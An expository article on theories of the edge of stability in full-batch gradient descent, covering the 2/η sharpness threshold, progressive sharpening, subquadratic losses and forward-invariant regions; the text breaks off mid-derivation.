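# Theoretical explanations of the edge of stability: self-stabilisation and the other mechanisms proposed in 2022

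## What gradient descent does at the edge of stability

Neural networks commonly enter a phase called the edge of stability when gradient descent trains them with a fixed learning rate. The curvature of the loss rises to the value at which classical theory predicts that training should break down. It then stays close to that value for the rest of the run, while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) named the phase and showed how widespread it is in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. In 2022 several groups of theorists proposed explanations.

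A neural network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network with those parameters does on the training examples, and training is a search for parameters that make it small. The gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

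θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η scales the step. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. Engineers rarely train this way, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples, takes far less computation per step. But the full-batch version has no randomness, so it is the natural place to begin.

How far a step can safely go depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the way. The second derivative measures this for a function of one variable, and the Hessian, the matrix of all second partial derivatives, measures it for a function of many variables. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness S(θ), and u is the corresponding eigenvector.

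### Why 2/η is the limit

The standard guarantee for gradient descent is the descent lemma. Suppose the sharpness is at most some number ℓ everywhere. To first order, one step changes the loss by −η‖∇L‖², and curvature can add back at most ½ℓη²‖∇L‖². Adding the two gives the lemma as Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) write it in *Self-Stabilization*:

L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≤ L(θ) − ½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L(θ)‖²

If η is below 2/ℓ, the subtracted term is positive and every step lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/ℓ, a common rule of thumb for the learning rate. For a fixed η, the same condition requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η, the stability threshold.

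The lemma alone does not show that 2/η is a real limit, because gradient descent may still work where the guarantee no longer holds. A quadratic loss shows that the limit is real. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) uses L(a, b) = 20a² + b². Its second derivatives are 40 in the a direction and 2 in the b direction, so the sharpness is 40 everywhere, and a gradient step multiplies a by 1 − 40η and b by 1 − 2η.

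With η = 2/39 the multiplier for a is −41/39. Each step moves a to the opposite side of the valley and about 5% further from the minimum, so after a hundred steps the error in a is roughly 150 times its original size. The b coordinate shrinks by a factor of 35/39 per step, but the run still diverges because a keeps growing. With η = 2/41 the multiplier for a is −39/41, so a still changes sign at every step but shrinks towards zero. At η = 2/40 the multiplier is exactly −1, and a alternates between the same two points forever.

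On any quadratic, gradient descent evolves separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Each step multiplies the displacement from the optimum along an eigenvector with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the displacement oscillates and grows exponentially.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) bases its analysis on an exact version of the lemma. Let d be the step and r the curvature in the direction of d, averaged over the step with more weight on its beginning. Then the change in the loss equals −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr), so the loss falls exactly when r is below 2/η. The sharpness is the curvature in the direction where it is largest, and a step usually points only partly along u, so sharpness slightly above 2/η does not by itself make the loss rise. The loss rises once the oscillation along u is large enough to dominate the step.

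The Hessian of a neural network loss varies with θ, but near any given θ the loss is approximated by its second-order Taylor expansion, a quadratic with the Hessian at that point. Where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, gradient descent on this quadratic would diverge along u. Researchers conventionally inferred that successful training must stay in regions where the sharpness is below 2/η.

### What Cohen and colleagues measured

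Their main test case was a small fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units each, that learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained it to 99% accuracy, once with mean squared error as the loss and once with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

The mean squared error run used η = 2/600, which was small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout training, and this rise is called progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy, the sharpness also rose but fell at the very end, because the second derivative of that loss with respect to the network's output shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes confident in its correct answers.

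Then they raised the learning rate to 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed past 200, and for the next 215 steps the position along u flipped back and forth with growing amplitude, as the coordinate a does in the example above. At first the swings were too small to matter, and the loss kept falling smoothly until it spiked around step 215. On a quadratic the loss would have diverged, but here it came back down and resumed its decline, with frequent short rises. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training. The excess over 2/η was minuscule with mean squared error and small but visible with cross-entropy.

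Cohen and colleagues tested how well a quadratic approximation predicts gradient descent by switching, at a chosen step, from the true loss to its second-order Taylor approximation around that point. Before the threshold, this run nearly coincided with gradient descent on the true loss. At the edge of stability, the run on the approximation quickly diverged, while the run on the true loss made uneven progress. Whatever keeps training going therefore lies in the parts of the loss that a quadratic leaves out.

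In the most telling experiment, they trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then lowered η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only near 300. So the network had tended to sharpen all along, and the step size had been holding the sharpness near 200. They saw the same thing with a convolutional network and with both losses.

Momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, changes the threshold on a quadratic from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak's version and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov's, where β is the momentum parameter. At β = 0.9 these are about 3.8/η and 1.36/η. In the experiments, the sharpness rose to the new threshold in each case and then levelled off or oscillated around it. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the two methods move the threshold in opposite directions.

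The pattern held for eleven small architectures on the CIFAR-10 subset, for a Transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) on a text-prediction task, and for three standard image networks on the full CIFAR-10 set. To measure how far sharpness would rise without instability, Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows as η goes to zero. Sharpness rose greatly in the standard networks, going from 6.4 to 2,227.6 in a VGG network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Keeping that network below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, well above the stable limit, it finished in 329 steps. The stable rate is too slow to be practical, so at least for networks like these, full-batch training normally happens at the edge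 of stability.

Following the classical rule by resetting η to 1/S at every step ensures that the loss falls each time. In their test, however, this performed worse than a fixed η of one over the initial sharpness, because progressive sharpening kept shrinking the step size.

An explanation that predicts the edge of stability in every case would be wrong. Sharpness rises much less in wide or shallow networks and in networks trained on easy or small datasets, and some of these never reach the threshold at ordinary learning rates. With ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, the plateau sometimes begins a little below 2/η. A deep linear network reached the threshold with hardly any bumps in its loss. Several eigenvalues can also reach the threshold. With mean squared error, each of the six largest rose past 2/η and levelled off just above it, while with cross-entropy some stopped lower.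 Sharpness typically settles near 2/η in full-batch training, but under SGD with small batches the full-batch sharpness need not do so, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes, and smaller batches tend to keep it lower.

Later experiments have reproduced the central finding. Litman trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.5 and found that the sharpness levelled off near 4, which is 2/η. The companion site to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025) shows the sharpness of a Vision Transformer levelling off at 2/η for η = 0.02 and η = 0.01.

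### What earlier work had seen

Wu, Ma and E had already observed part of this in 2018, in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. They trained a small network to near-zero loss on 1,000 images of clothing. With full-batch learning rates η of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the final sharpness averaged 39.3, 19.6, 3.9 and 1.9, just below the stability thresholds 2/η of 40, 20, 4 and 2. This closeness surprised them, because stability requires only that the sharpness not exceed the threshold. They tentatively suggested that it arose because sharp minima are far more numerous than flat ones. Progressive sharpening is a better explanation, because it accounts for the exception in their data. At η = 0.01 the sharpness ended at 53.5, well short of the threshold of 200, as one would expect if training ended before the sharpness could reach it.

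Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, came closer still. Their simplified model assumed that sharpness rises while training is stable and falls when it is not. With the full batch, their stability condition reduces to sharpness of at most 2/η, so together the two assumptions amount to conjecturing the edge of stability. But their experiments used only SGD, where the sharpness does not settle at such a definite value. Cohen and colleagues also recall an earlier experiment from the same line of work, in which removing all movement along u from SGD made the sharpness rise further than usual. This is early evidence that the oscillation itself holds the sharpness down.

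The third precursor concerns runs that begin above the threshold. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solved a model with two weight vectors v and w of length n, output f = v·w/√n, and loss f²/2. Let λ = (‖v‖² + ‖w‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero. One step of gradient descent gives, exactly,

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

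λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

When ηλ starts between 2 and 4 and n is large, the terms in f²/n are negligible at first. Each step therefore multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ, and its magnitude grows as it would on a quadratic. After a number of steps proportional to log n, f² is comparable to n and the second equation begins to change λ noticeably. Because ηλ is below 4, every update lowers λ. Once λ drops below 2/η, the output shrinks, and training converges to a flatter minimum than any near the starting point. This is called the catapult effect. If ηλ starts above 4, λ grows too and the run diverges.

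Real networks behaved similarly. In a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and in a large image network, the loss rose sharply and fell back within about ten steps, and the curvature dropped below 2/η. The largest workable learning rate for ReLU networks was about 12 divided by the initial curvature, compared with 4 divided by the initial curvature in the model.

The catapult shows that instability can end on its own, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of small catapults. But in the solved model λ never increases while ηλ is below 4, so a run that gets below the threshold stays there, and an endless series would need something that keeps pushing the sharpness back up.

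### Five questions for any explanation

The observations leave five things to explain, and an account can succeed on some of them while leaving others untouched.

1. **Why does the sharpness rise?** The stability analysis gives no reason for it. Cohen and colleagues left the question open, and Damian and colleagues take the rise as an assumption. It is not universal, either: *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) ties it to conditions on the initial sharpness and the learning rate.

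2. **Why does training not diverge?** A quadratic gives the wrong answer here, so an explanation has to use some other feature of the loss, whether its shape far from the minimum or the third-order terms of its Taylor expansion.

3. **What keeps the sharpness near 2/η?** Avoiding divergence is not enough, since one good catapult could leave a network far below the threshold for good. Litman objects that earlier analyses describe how sharpness regulates itself near 2/η without showing why training from an arbitrary start must get there.

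4. **Why does the loss still fall?** At the edge the descent lemma no longer promises a decrease at any step, and many individual steps do raise the loss. Over hundreds of steps it goes down anyway.

5. **Where in parameter space does training end up?** For many networks gradient descent stays close to gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, and then the two part. Gradient flow goes on into sharper regions that gradient descent never enters, so the two can arrive at different solutions. *Central Flows* treats this path as more important than the details of the oscillation.

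## A loss that flattens away from its minimum

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so once gradient descent becomes unstable on it, the oscillation keeps growing. If the curvature instead fell with distance from the minimum, a growing oscillation would reach flatter regions, where the same learning rate is no longer too large, and would stop growing. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) based their explanation of the edge of stability on this idea in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*. They call such a loss subquadratic because it rises more slowly than the parabola that matches it at the minimum.

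The idea came from plots of the loss in trained networks. The researchers used gradient descent to train two image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, and a third, DenseNet121, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100. They trained until the loss had almost stopped falling, and assumed that the parameters were then oscillating around a minimum. They then picked a point on the training path and computed the loss along the line through it in the direction of the gradient, because gradient descent takes its next step along that line. In all three networks, the loss near the minimum was convex but rose more slowly than a parabola. Second differences of the plotted values, which are proportional to an estimate of the curvature, confirmed the flattening. Over a wider range, the loss of VGG11 looked like a small sharp well inside a large flat one.

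### Why the oscillation settles at a fixed size

In one dimension the consequences can be worked out exactly. Let f(x) be a symmetric loss with its minimum at 0, and let the curvature f'' be positive everywhere, fall strictly as |x| grows, and approach zero far away. Gradient descent converges to the minimum if η is at most 2/f''(0). If η is larger, the minimum repels it, but there is exactly one pair of points ±x between which it can jump forever. A step from x lands on −x when x − ηf'(x) = −x, that is, when

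ηf'(x) = 2x

This is the same as f'(x)/x = 2/η. Because f'(0) = 0, the ratio f'(x)/x is the average curvature between 0 and x. It starts at f''(0), which exceeds 2/η, and falls steadily to zero as x grows, so it equals 2/η at exactly one positive x. Raising η lowers 2/η, which widens the orbit.

Gradient descent also finds this orbit. Call its positive point x*, and suppose the current point x_t is positive (the negative case is the mirror image). Comparing the actual step with the step from x* gives

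x_{t+1} + x* = (1 − ηc)(x_t − x*)

where c is the average curvature between x_t and x*. Now 2/η is the average curvature between 0 and x*, and c is always smaller than that. If x_t lies beyond x*, the stretch between them is flatter than everything inside x*. If x_t lies inside x*, the stretch is the outer and flatter part of the interval. Since c is also positive, 1 − ηc lies strictly between −1 and 1, so each step brings the iterate closer to one end of the orbit. The only exceptions are starting points from which some step lands exactly on 0, and a random starting point has probability zero of being one of them.

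For their simulations, Ma and colleagues used

f(x) = (1 + |x|) ln(1 + |x|) − |x|

The loss has a slope of size ln(1 + |x|) and a curvature of 1/(1 + |x|). The curvature at the minimum is 1, so gradient descent converges for η up to 2. With η = 3, gradient descent can oscillate between x and −x, where 3 ln(1 + x) = 2x, which gives x ≈ 1.14. A run that starts at 0.1 goes to −0.19, 0.33, −0.52, 0.74, −0.92, 1.04, −1.10 and 1.12. On a quadratic with curvature 1, each step would double the distance from the minimum, and the eighth would reach 25.6.

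In the published simulation the run starts at −5 with η = 5, and η drops to 3 at step 100 and to 1 at step 150. Solving the orbit equation for each learning rate gives:

| η | Threshold 2/η | Orbit | Curvature at the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | ±4.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.67 | ±1.14 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2.00 | none: converges to 0 | – |

At η = 3 the threshold of 0.67 lies between the curvature at the minimum, 1, and the curvature at the orbit, 0.47. The average curvature over the jump equals the threshold. Litman later generalised this to any twice-differentiable loss, proving that gradient descent returns to the same point after two steps exactly when the step is an eigenvector of the Hessian averaged along the step, with eigenvalue 2/η.

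In the one-dimensional picture, the curvature at the points gradient descent visits is below 2/η, but Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness at those points and found it at or slightly above 2/η. The gap closes as the orbit shrinks, so the picture is compatible with the measurements if real oscillations are small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes. Litman's CIFAR-10 run is some evidence that they are, since the curvature averaged along the step and the sharpness at the iterates both levelled off near 2/η.

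Mulayoff and Stich (2026) show more cleanly that the flattening matters in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*. They ran gradient descent on x²/2 − x⁴/4 and on x²/2 + x⁴/4, starting between −1 and 1. Both functions have curvature 1 at the minimum, so both have a threshold of η = 2. On x²/2 − x⁴/4, whose curvature falls with distance from the minimum, the iterates settle into a stable oscillation just past η = 2. At larger η they pass through longer cycles and chaos, diverging only beyond η = 4. On x²/2 + x⁴/4 they diverge as soon as η exceeds 2. The function x²/2 − x⁴/4 turns downwards at |x| = 1 and has no lowest value, so the flattening need not extend over the whole line to contain an oscillation that starts near the minimum.

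### More than one direction

The theorem extends directly to a loss that is a sum of one-dimensional subquadratic functions along perpendicular directions, because gradient descent then acts on each direction separately. The position along a direction shrinks to zero if η is at most 2 divided by the curvature in that direction, and otherwise settles into its own orbit. Any two oscillating coordinates can be on the same side of the minimum at each step or on opposite sides, so k unstable directions allow 2^(k−1) different period-two orbits. The starting point determines which one the run reaches.

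Ma and colleagues also proved a result for a much wider class, which includes nonconvex losses. The loss must have a single minimum, and the size of its gradient must grow more slowly than the distance from that minimum. The downhill direction must also always point at least partly towards the minimum: the component of the gradient along the line to the minimum must be at least a fixed fraction c of the gradient's length. Let D be the current distance and g the length of the gradient. One step then changes the squared distance by at most

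−ηg(2cD − ηg)

Far from the minimum, g is small relative to D, so the bracket is positive and the step reduces the distance. A step from closer to the minimum may increase the distance, but only up to a finite limit. A large enough ball around the minimum therefore traps the iterates, and every run ends up inside it whatever the learning rate. Ahn and colleagues studied similar invariant regions.

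The radius of the ball depends on η, and the theorem does not describe the motion inside it. The iterates may settle into an orbit or move chaotically, and they moved chaotically in simulations on two nonconvex functions, one of a single variable and one of two. The theorem therefore rules out divergence but does not by itself explain why sharpness should stay close to 2/η or why the loss should fall.

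### Drift along a valley

An isolated minimum cannot explain the falling loss. Once gradient descent is jumping between x and −x on a symmetric function, the loss is the same at every step. But networks with many more parameters than they need have whole manifolds of minimisers, and the curvature can vary along them. To model this, Ma and colleagues took a valley

F(x, y) = f(h(x)y)

where f is subquadratic, the number y is the position across the valley, the vector x is the position along it, and h is a positive function. Every point with y = 0 is a minimiser. The curvature across the valley floor is h(x)²f''(0), so the valley is flatter where h is smaller.

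One step of gradient descent gives

x → x − ηf'(h(x)y) y∇h(x)

y → y − ηf'(h(x)y) h(x)

Now suppose that h changes so slowly along the path that y has time to settle into its orbit. Each step then takes y to −y, which requires ηf'(h(x)y) = 2y/h(x). Substituting this into the update for x gives

x → x − 2y²∇h(x)/h(x) = x − 2y²∇log h(x)

So while y jumps from side to side, x follows gradient descent on log h with a learning rate of 2y². This rate doesn't depend on the sign of y, so jumps in either direction push x towards flatter parts of the valley.

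The loss falls along with h. Let z = h(x)y be the argument of f, so that the orbit condition becomes f'(z)/z = 2/(ηh²). As h decreases, the right-hand side grows, so z must shrink, and the loss f(z) shrinks with it. The drift ends when h²f''(0) has fallen to 2/η, because the orbit then has zero width. In a run that starts in too sharp a part of the valley, the sharpness therefore falls until it is close to 2/η.

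Their example is f(x₂/(1 + 0.01x₁)), with the same f as before and η = 3. The valley flattens as x₁ increases. Starting from (1, 1), the formula gives a drift of about 0.02 per step, and the curvature across the floor falls to 2/3 at x₁ ≈ 22.5, where the drift must stop. In the simulation, gradient descent followed the formula closely. It slowed down as the jumps became smaller and eventually stopped.

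Full-batch gradient descent drifts only until it becomes stable, whereas the random noise in SGD can carry the parameters all the way to the flattest minimiser. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves a version of the gradient descent result for least-squares problems with more parameters than they need. In one regime, the sharpness decreases steadily and falls below 2/η after a finite number of steps. The oscillation then decays exponentially, and the run converges to a minimiser that is not the flattest. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) does not require the special form f(h(x)y). Its main assumptions are that the loss has continuous fourth derivatives, that one eigenvalue of the Hessian is strictly the largest at every minimiser, and that the oscillation remains stable all along the manifold. Under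 these conditions, the iterates again drift towards lower sharpness.

The assumption that y settles quickly is reasonable only for part of training. *Rod Flow* (2026) distinguishes the entry into the edge of stability, when the gradient's size spikes and fluctuates wildly, from a later steady state, when the gradient's size varies smoothly and the sharpness stays at 2/η. The drift formula suits the steady state much better than the entry.

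Ma and colleagues used the same drift to explain why it can help to delay lowering the learning rate. They cut η from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 250 in one run and at epoch 500 in another, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The later cut gave better test accuracy, even though accuracy had almost stopped improving before epoch 250. Their model has a wide flat valley crossed by a small sharp one, like the two wells in the VGG11 plot. With a large η, the iterate bounces between the walls of the wide valley and drifts towards the crossing, while the loss hardly changes. In a simulation they cut η from 2.5 to 0.25 at step 650, 700 or 750. The loss was similar at all three steps, but the time to convergence afterwards differed drastically, because after an early cut the iterate covers the remaining distance slowly.

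### Where the flattening could come from

Ma and colleagues proposed that training data of unequal magnitude is part of the cause of this flattening, and built a small network to show how. It has one parameter w, three ReLU units and a positive input x, and it outputs |wx| when |wx| is at most 1 and exactly 1 otherwise. The target is always 0 and the loss is the squared error. Each training example contributes x²w² to the loss when |w| is at most 1/x, and a constant 1 beyond that. The larger the input, the narrower and sharper the example's loss is around w = 0.

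The total loss is the average of these bowls. Take three inputs of size 1, 10 and 100. For |w| below 0.01, all three contribute to the curvature, which is 2(1 + 100 + 10,000)/3, or about 6,700. Between 0.01 and 0.1, the largest input has saturated and the curvature is about 67. Between 0.1 and 1, only the smallest input still contributes and the curvature is about 0.67. The loss therefore has wells at distinct scales, as in the wide plot of VGG11. If the inputs are instead spread evenly between 0 and some C, the loss is quadratic up to |w| = 1/C and then equals 1 − 2/(3C|w|), which grows more and more slowly.

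The mechanism requires saturation, because if each example's loss were quadratic in w, their sum would be quadratic too, however unequal the inputs. For deeper networks, Ma and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying an input by k has the same effect as multiplying every weight by k^(1/L). Two examples that differ only in length therefore have loss surfaces of the same shape at different scales. They add that standardising the data does not remove the effect, since individual examples can still differ in length by orders of magnitude. The mechanism could therefore operate in real networks, but they did not test whether it produced the shapes they had measured, for instance by rescaling all the images to equal length and repeating the plots, and they present it as one cause among several.

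### How well the account fits real networks

The measurements cover three networks, each along a single line, at a stage when the loss had nearly stopped falling. The edge of stability usually begins long before that, when the network still has most of its fitting to do. The valley model has the same limitation, since every point on its floor already has the lowest possible loss. It can explain how the loss added by the oscillation disappears, but not how a network at the edge keeps learning to fit its data.

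Other measurements found little flattening. Mutschler and Zell (2021), in *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective*, trained a ResNet-20 on 8% of CIFAR-10 with SGD and, at each of 10,000 steps, computed the full-batch loss at 167 points along the direction of the step. The curves were almost parabolic, and two other networks gave similar results. However, the steps followed mini-batch gradients, which are noisy and may point mostly away from the few sharpest directions, where the flattening would matter most. Both findings can be true, but together they suggest that subquadratic growth depends on the direction and should not be assumed for the loss as a whole.

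Ma and colleagues hold that a quadratic approximation is accurate only very close to the minimum. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this for language models in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a model with 150 million parameters, saved it after every 10% of training, and continued from each saved copy with a quadratic approximation in place of the true loss. From copies saved in the first half of training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the full training run. From the copy saved at 90%, it did so for 8.4% to 10% of the run, depending on the batch size. But their schedule lowered the learning rate towards the end, and they evaluated a running average of the parameters, which cancels much of any oscillation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that quadratics can predict the slow progress of training, but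 weak evidence about what limits the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues tested that more directly, and found that the quadratic approximation diverged quickly with a fixed learning rate at the edge of stability.

The theorems also rely on strong assumptions. Real networks do not have a single minimum, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the loss grows subquadratically only within some distance of one. Damian and colleagues and Chen and Bruna (2023), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, both treat the subquadratic shape as an assumption of the theory. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, objects that subquadratic conditions require the third derivative at the minimum to be exactly zero, which is unlikely outside specially built examples. Gan's weaker condition on the derivatives at the minimum still guarantees a stable orbit. Mulayoff and Stich show that in several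 dimensions the oscillation can stay contained when the curvature along u rises with distance, provided the oscillation pushes the parameters sideways strongly enough. Flattening along u is therefore one way to contain the oscillation, but a network could stay stable without it.

The most serious gap is that these models don't explain the rise in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues saw. In the one-dimensional model, an iterate that starts far out on the flat part of the curve meets higher curvature as it approaches the minimum. But in their network, the sharpness had already passed 2/η while the swings along u were still tiny, so the rise must have come from movement in other directions. In the valley model, movement along the floor only lowers the sharpness.

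In their experiment, the sharpness began to climb again after they lowered the learning rate. In the valley model, a run that had finished drifting at the old learning rate would sit on a part of the floor with sharpness near the old threshold. That point would be comfortably stable at the lower learning rate, so the sharpness would stay where it was. Something has to keep pushing real networks towards sharper regions, and a loss that flattens away from its minimum does not do this.

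## Why unstable training stays bounded

Ma and colleagues explained how a subquadratic loss can contain an oscillation, but only for runs that already oscillate around a minimum. In the same month, April 2022, Ahn and colleagues studied the problem without assuming that a minimum is near. They asked why gradient descent neither settles nor diverges when the learning rate is too large.

### Why gradient descent cannot settle at a sharp point

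Gradient descent stops moving only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Close to such a point it behaves as it would on a quadratic, so the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector grows if the eigenvalue is negative or above 2/η. Ahn and colleagues prove that if every stationary point in a region has at least one such eigenvalue, then the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to any of them has zero volume.

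Gradient descent on the quadratic 20a² + b² with η = 2/39 converges if a starts at exactly 0, because only b moves. These exceptional starting points form a line, which has zero area in the plane.

The proof extends this picture to curved losses using the stable manifold theorem, a classical result about maps applied repeatedly. Each stationary point has a small ball around it such that any run that stays in the ball forever lies on a smooth surface through the point. Displacements grow along at least one eigenvector, and the surface has one dimension for each of the others, so it has zero volume. A run that converges to the point eventually stays in the ball, so its starting point reaches the surface after finitely many steps. If a gradient step never maps a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume, the set of these starting points also has zero volume. Countably many balls cover all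 the stationary points, even if the points form a continuous manifold, and a union of countably many sets of zero volume still has zero volume.

The theorem can fail without the no-squashing condition. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives the example of a function that equals θ² for |θ| > 2 and ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for |θ| ≤ 2. With η = ½, one step takes every point with |θ| > 2 exactly to 0. This point is a local maximum, where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there, an outcome the theorem excludes when the condition holds.

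Ahn and colleagues assumed the condition. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, criticised them for not checking that it holds for models used in practice, and proved it for linear networks with squared loss. Their 2025 paper covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and activations such as ReLU and sigmoid, at almost every learning rate. The theorem also requires that no stationary point have an eigenvalue of exactly 1/η. This is harder to guarantee on a manifold of minimisers, where the eigenvalues can vary continuously, although Ahn and colleagues note that the proof still works if balls around the other stationary points cover those that violate this requirement.

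For some losses the theorem rules out every minimum. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar give the example ½(1 − xy)², whose minima lie along the curve xy = 1, where the sharpness x² + y² is at least 2. At η = 0.4 the threshold is 5, so gradient descent can converge to the minima with x² + y² below 5. At η = 1.1 the threshold is 1.82, so every minimum is too sharp and almost no run converges.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that training doesn't end up at a flatter stationary point because networks often have none nearby, although for most losses one could exist elsewhere. Their argument applies to networks with normalisation layers, in which some group of weights ζ can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the output. The data part of the loss is then constant along the direction of ζ, so its gradient has no component in that direction. Weight decay, a penalty γ‖θ‖² that keeps weights small,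 adds a gradient of 2γζ along ζ. The data gradient cannot cancel this, so the loss has no stationary point unless ζ = 0. Real implementations add a small constant ε to the normaliser, which creates stationary points, but their sharpness is of order 1/ε.

This covers only part of the evidence, because the main test network of Cohen and colleagues reached the edge of stability without normalisation layers.

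### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

A set of parameter settings is forward-invariant if a gradient descent step from any point in the set ends in the set. A run that enters a bounded set of this kind cannot diverge, even if it moves irregularly within the set.

Ahn and colleagues built one by passing the diverging quadratic through tanh, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1. The new loss, tanh(20a² + b²), has almost the same shape as the quadratic near the minimum, so η = 2/39 is still too large there. But its gradient has an extra factor, 1 − tanh²(20a² + b²), which falls rapidly to zero away from the minimum, so no step changes a by more than about 0.26. Each step also moves a towards zero, so it can overshoot zero by at most 0.26. A run that starts with |a| ≤ 0.26 therefore stays within that range. Since every step also shrinks b slightly, any rectangle with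 |a| ≤ 0.26 and |b| ≤ B is forward-invariant.

However, the run does not reach the minimum. As b shrinks toward zero, a ends up jumping between about +0.09 and −0.09, and the loss stays near 0.16. Forward-invariance explains only why training does not diverge.

Gradient descent makes progress on their smallest neural example, a single neuron with weights θ₁ and θ₂ that has to output 0 for the input 1. The linear version has loss (θ₁θ₂)² and the tanh version has loss (θ₁ tanh θ₂)². Both start at (13, 0.01) with η = 2/150. Every point with θ₂ = 0 is a minimum with sharpness 2θ₁², so both runs start beside a minimum with sharpness 338, above the stability threshold of 2/η = 150. At first, each step multiplies θ₂ by about −3.5 in both versions.

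In the linear version, θ₂ keeps growing until it destabilises θ₁ too, and the run diverges within about ten steps. In the tanh version, a step can change θ₂ by at most about 1.74 while θ₁ is between 0 and 13. Each step also multiplies θ₁ by a factor between 0.97 and 1. A run that starts in the rectangle with 0 ≤ θ₁ ≤ 13 and |θ₂| ≤ 1.74 therefore never leaves it. Inside the rectangle, the jumps in θ₂ push θ₁ down towards flatter minima, until 2θ₁² is close to 150 and the run converges. Ma and colleagues described the same kind of drift along a valley.

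To see whether activation functions play this role in larger networks, Ahn and colleagues trained three versions of Cohen and colleagues' main test network, with cross-entropy loss and η = 2/30. The version without activation functions diverged, but the tanh and ReLU versions converged. They concluded that activation functions create a bounded forward-invariant set near the minima.

That goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment shows that training diverges at this learning rate when the activations are removed, but Ahn and colleagues did not identify a forward-invariant set for either of the networks that did not diverge. The tanh argument does not directly apply to ReLU, which does not level off for large inputs. Training can also remain stable without an activation function at some learning rates, since one of the networks that stayed at the threshold in Cohen and colleagues'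 experiments was linear.

Forward-invariance alone does not guarantee that training stays bounded, because the invariant set can itself be unbounded. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) tested on quadratics a generalisation of gradient descent that measures step length differently. They found a forward-invariant set of directions from which every run diverges exponentially.

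### What oscillation does to the loss

A bounded run could still have a loss that goes nowhere. To describe how the loss changes, Ahn and colleagues define the relative progress of a step:

RP(θ) = [L(θ − η∇L(θ)) − L(θ)] / (η‖∇L(θ)‖²)

A relative progress of −1 means the step reduced the loss by the full first-order prediction, η‖∇L‖², and 0 means the loss did not change. In their tanh network on CIFAR-10, relative progress settled near −1 at small learning rates. At learning rates beyond the stable range, it hovered around 0, although the loss fell faster overall than at small learning rates.

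Their second quantity, directional smoothness, measures how much the gradient changes over a move from θ to θ − v:

D(θ; v) = ⟨v, ∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ − v)⟩ / ‖v‖²

D is the curvature of the loss in the direction of v, averaged evenly along the step from θ to θ − v. Suppose gradient descent is bouncing across a valley, so that the slope along v changes sign after the step but keeps about the same size: ⟨v, ∇L(θ − v)⟩ ≈ −⟨v, ∇L(θ)⟩. With v = η∇L(θ), the numerator becomes 2η‖∇L‖² and the denominator is η²‖∇L‖², so D is approximately 2/η. A run that oscillates like this has an average curvature of about 2/η along its steps, whatever the loss looks like elsewhere.

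An exact identity links the two quantities. Write g for ∇L(θ) and let τ run from 0 to 1 as the point moves from θ to θ − ηg. The loss changes at the rate −η⟨g, ∇L(θ − ητg)⟩. By the definition of D, this equals

−η‖g‖² + η²τ‖g‖² D(θ; ητg)

Integrating over τ and dividing by η‖g‖² gives

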